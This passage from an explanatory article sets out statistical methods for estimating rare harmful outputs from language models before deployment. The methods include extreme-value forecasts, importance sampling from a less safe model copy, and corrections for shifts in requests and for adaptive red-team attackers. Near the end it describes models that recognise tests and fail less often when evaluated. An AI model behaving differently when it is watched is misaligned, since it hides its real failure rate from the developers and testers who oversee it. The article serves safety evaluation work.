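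The idea could still help a chatbot developer, who can take *P*(*x*) from real traffic and count the suite's tests for each kind of request. The threshold *τ* should depend on the failure rate that matters. Five tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 45% on that rate, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. With *τ* = 300, most traffic may fall in the blind spot, but the developer will at least know which kinds of request need more tests.

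### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Counting failures treats every safe answer alike, although one query may fail once in 1,000 tries and another once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A larger deployment will probably include riskier queries than any in the test, so the researchers also forecast the highest elicitation probability among its queries.

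The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then plot each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare events such as record floods, the top end of such a plot should often be close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it to a share of 1/*n* to forecast the score of the riskiest of *n* queries.

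Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. On a straight line through those two points, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
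| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 queries once, the test would probably have shown no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that fails about a quarter of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can approach 100% even if no single query fails often, just as the chance of success grows with repeated attempts at one goal.

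To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 forbidden subjects. For four versions of Claude, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000.

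The average error was much larger than those percentages suggest. It was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fitted line. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

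Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a model can calculate in a single step, but a real failure can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, which is encouraging, although searching for a keyword is still a crude way to detect failures.

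Jones and colleagues could check forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. A deployment with 10 million queries a day is 10,000 times larger than a test of 1,000 queries, and a year at that rate is more than a million times larger. They argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation along the same line. But the line depends on ten queries, and a small error in its slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further.

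### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring small elicitation probabilities directly takes a lot of computing. If a query fails once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make a deliberately less safe copy of the model, sample answers from it and correct for the difference between the two models.

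The correction weights each harmful answer by the probability that the real model would give that exact answer, divided by the probability that the copy would. Suppose 50 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the real model. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would most likely have shown no failures.

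The copy has to be clearly less safe than the real model, or failures will be as rare as before. But if it differs too much, most of its harmful answers will be ones the real model would almost never give, and a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of their queries to find the best setting.

The tests used five small open models and 313 harmful requests. The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per request but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions, and it saved the most effort when failures were rarest.

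StrongREJECT judged the answers to the harmful requests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, most of the responses it flagged were false alarms, though those responses came from jailbreak attacks and the proportion may differ for plain requests. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge will flag an answer, so even a precise estimate can be several times higher than the true rate of harmful answers.

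Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, giving 7,725 queries. Rewordings with similar meanings often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. A result for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle the same request from other users, who may word it differently.

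To test whether the estimates could predict risk on new queries, the researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to a test set and treated the rest as the deployment. If a share *F* of the test queries have failure probabilities no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a failure probability above that level is 1 − *F*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *F* = 99.9% and *n* = 1,000, that chance is 63%. The predictions closely matched the results in the larger set.

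This was an easy test because the "deployment" was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and almost every original request must have had versions in both sets, since the researchers split the rewordings at random. Holding back whole requests would have shown whether the method can predict failures on new subjects. The formula also relies on probabilities already seen in the test, so it assigns zero probability to a query riskier than the worst one tested.

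Jones and colleagues' fitted line can extend beyond the worst test query, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining it with their own sampling method. The sampling could supply accurate elicitation probabilities, and the line could extrapolate from them to larger deployments. The sampling method needs access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers have this access, but outside testers of a closed model usually don't.

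### When use stops resembling the tests

All these estimates assume that the tests resemble real use. A developer can adjust the zero-failure bound for a moderate change in the mix of requests. If no request becomes more than ten times as common as it was when the developer took the sample, and the system still responds to each in the same way, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so the upper bound goes from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

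Ordinary events can greatly increase the number of failures by changing what users ask about. Before the November 2026 midterms, the Dewey Square Group found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. If such questions made up 0.1% of a chatbot's 10 million daily conversations in spring and 3% in October, the same error rate would produce about 1,400 wrong or outdated answers a day in spring and about 42,000 in October. A random sample of 10,000 spring conversations would contain only about ten voting questions.

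A developer who has measured the failure rate for each kind of request can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of requests changes, but this doesn't work for kinds of request that nobody tested. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past queries or a small trial release, and acknowledge that neither accounts for changes over time. Users may also try new tasks because a new model is better at them. OpenAI's 2026 method of replaying recent conversations keeps the sample current, but those conversations come from people using the old model.

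An attacker can take a request that almost nobody sends and send it thousands of times, so an estimate can't safely assume any limit on how much the mix of requests will change. Angell and colleagues' rewordings show how much the choice of input matters. For each request in a subset of 100, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. With the rewordings, the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge flagged rose from 11% to 61% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 31% on Phi-4. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases written by Grok-3, not attempts to defeat the models' safeguards.

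Attackers who adapt can do better still. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.1 was more than six times that of the human attacks. A forecast based on the human attacks would have greatly underestimated GPT-Red's success rate, no matter how many human attacks were included. Jones and colleagues modelled only attackers who don't adapt, so their forecasts apply to someone who keeps drawing queries from the same source.

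A developer can still bound a specified adaptive attacker's chance of success by counting whole campaigns instead of single attempts. If 30 independent campaigns, each with a fresh start and the same budget, all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next campaign's chance of success is about 10%. This is much less impressive than "no successes in 30,000 attempts", but it is valid for that attacker. It doesn't apply to an attacker with a larger budget or a different method.

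**Models that recognise a test.** A model that recognises a test may respond differently than it would to the same request in real use. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Ten thousand tests would show about five failures instead of 100. If it recognised every test, none would show a failure, and the 3/*n* bound would keep falling as the developer ran more tests while the real failure rate stayed at 1%. Good–Turing estimates and extreme-value forecasts would also fail, because the failures they need would be missing from the data.

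OpenAI's replay method provides some evidence of the size of this gap in practice. Its estimated rates of unwanted behaviour for several GPT-5 models were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates in real use, so for those behaviours the models can't have acted very differently in the replays. Replayed conversations are hard to distinguish from real ones because everything before the final answer is real. Agents are harder to test this way. A tester usually has to simulate the email accounts, files and payments the agent would use, and the simulation may contain signs that it isn't real.

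A developer can look for such an effect by comparing failure rates on artificial tests and real requests of the same kind. A much lower rate on the artificial tests could mean that the model recognises them as tests or that they are easier. Making the same tests more realistic without changing the task would help distinguish the two explanations.
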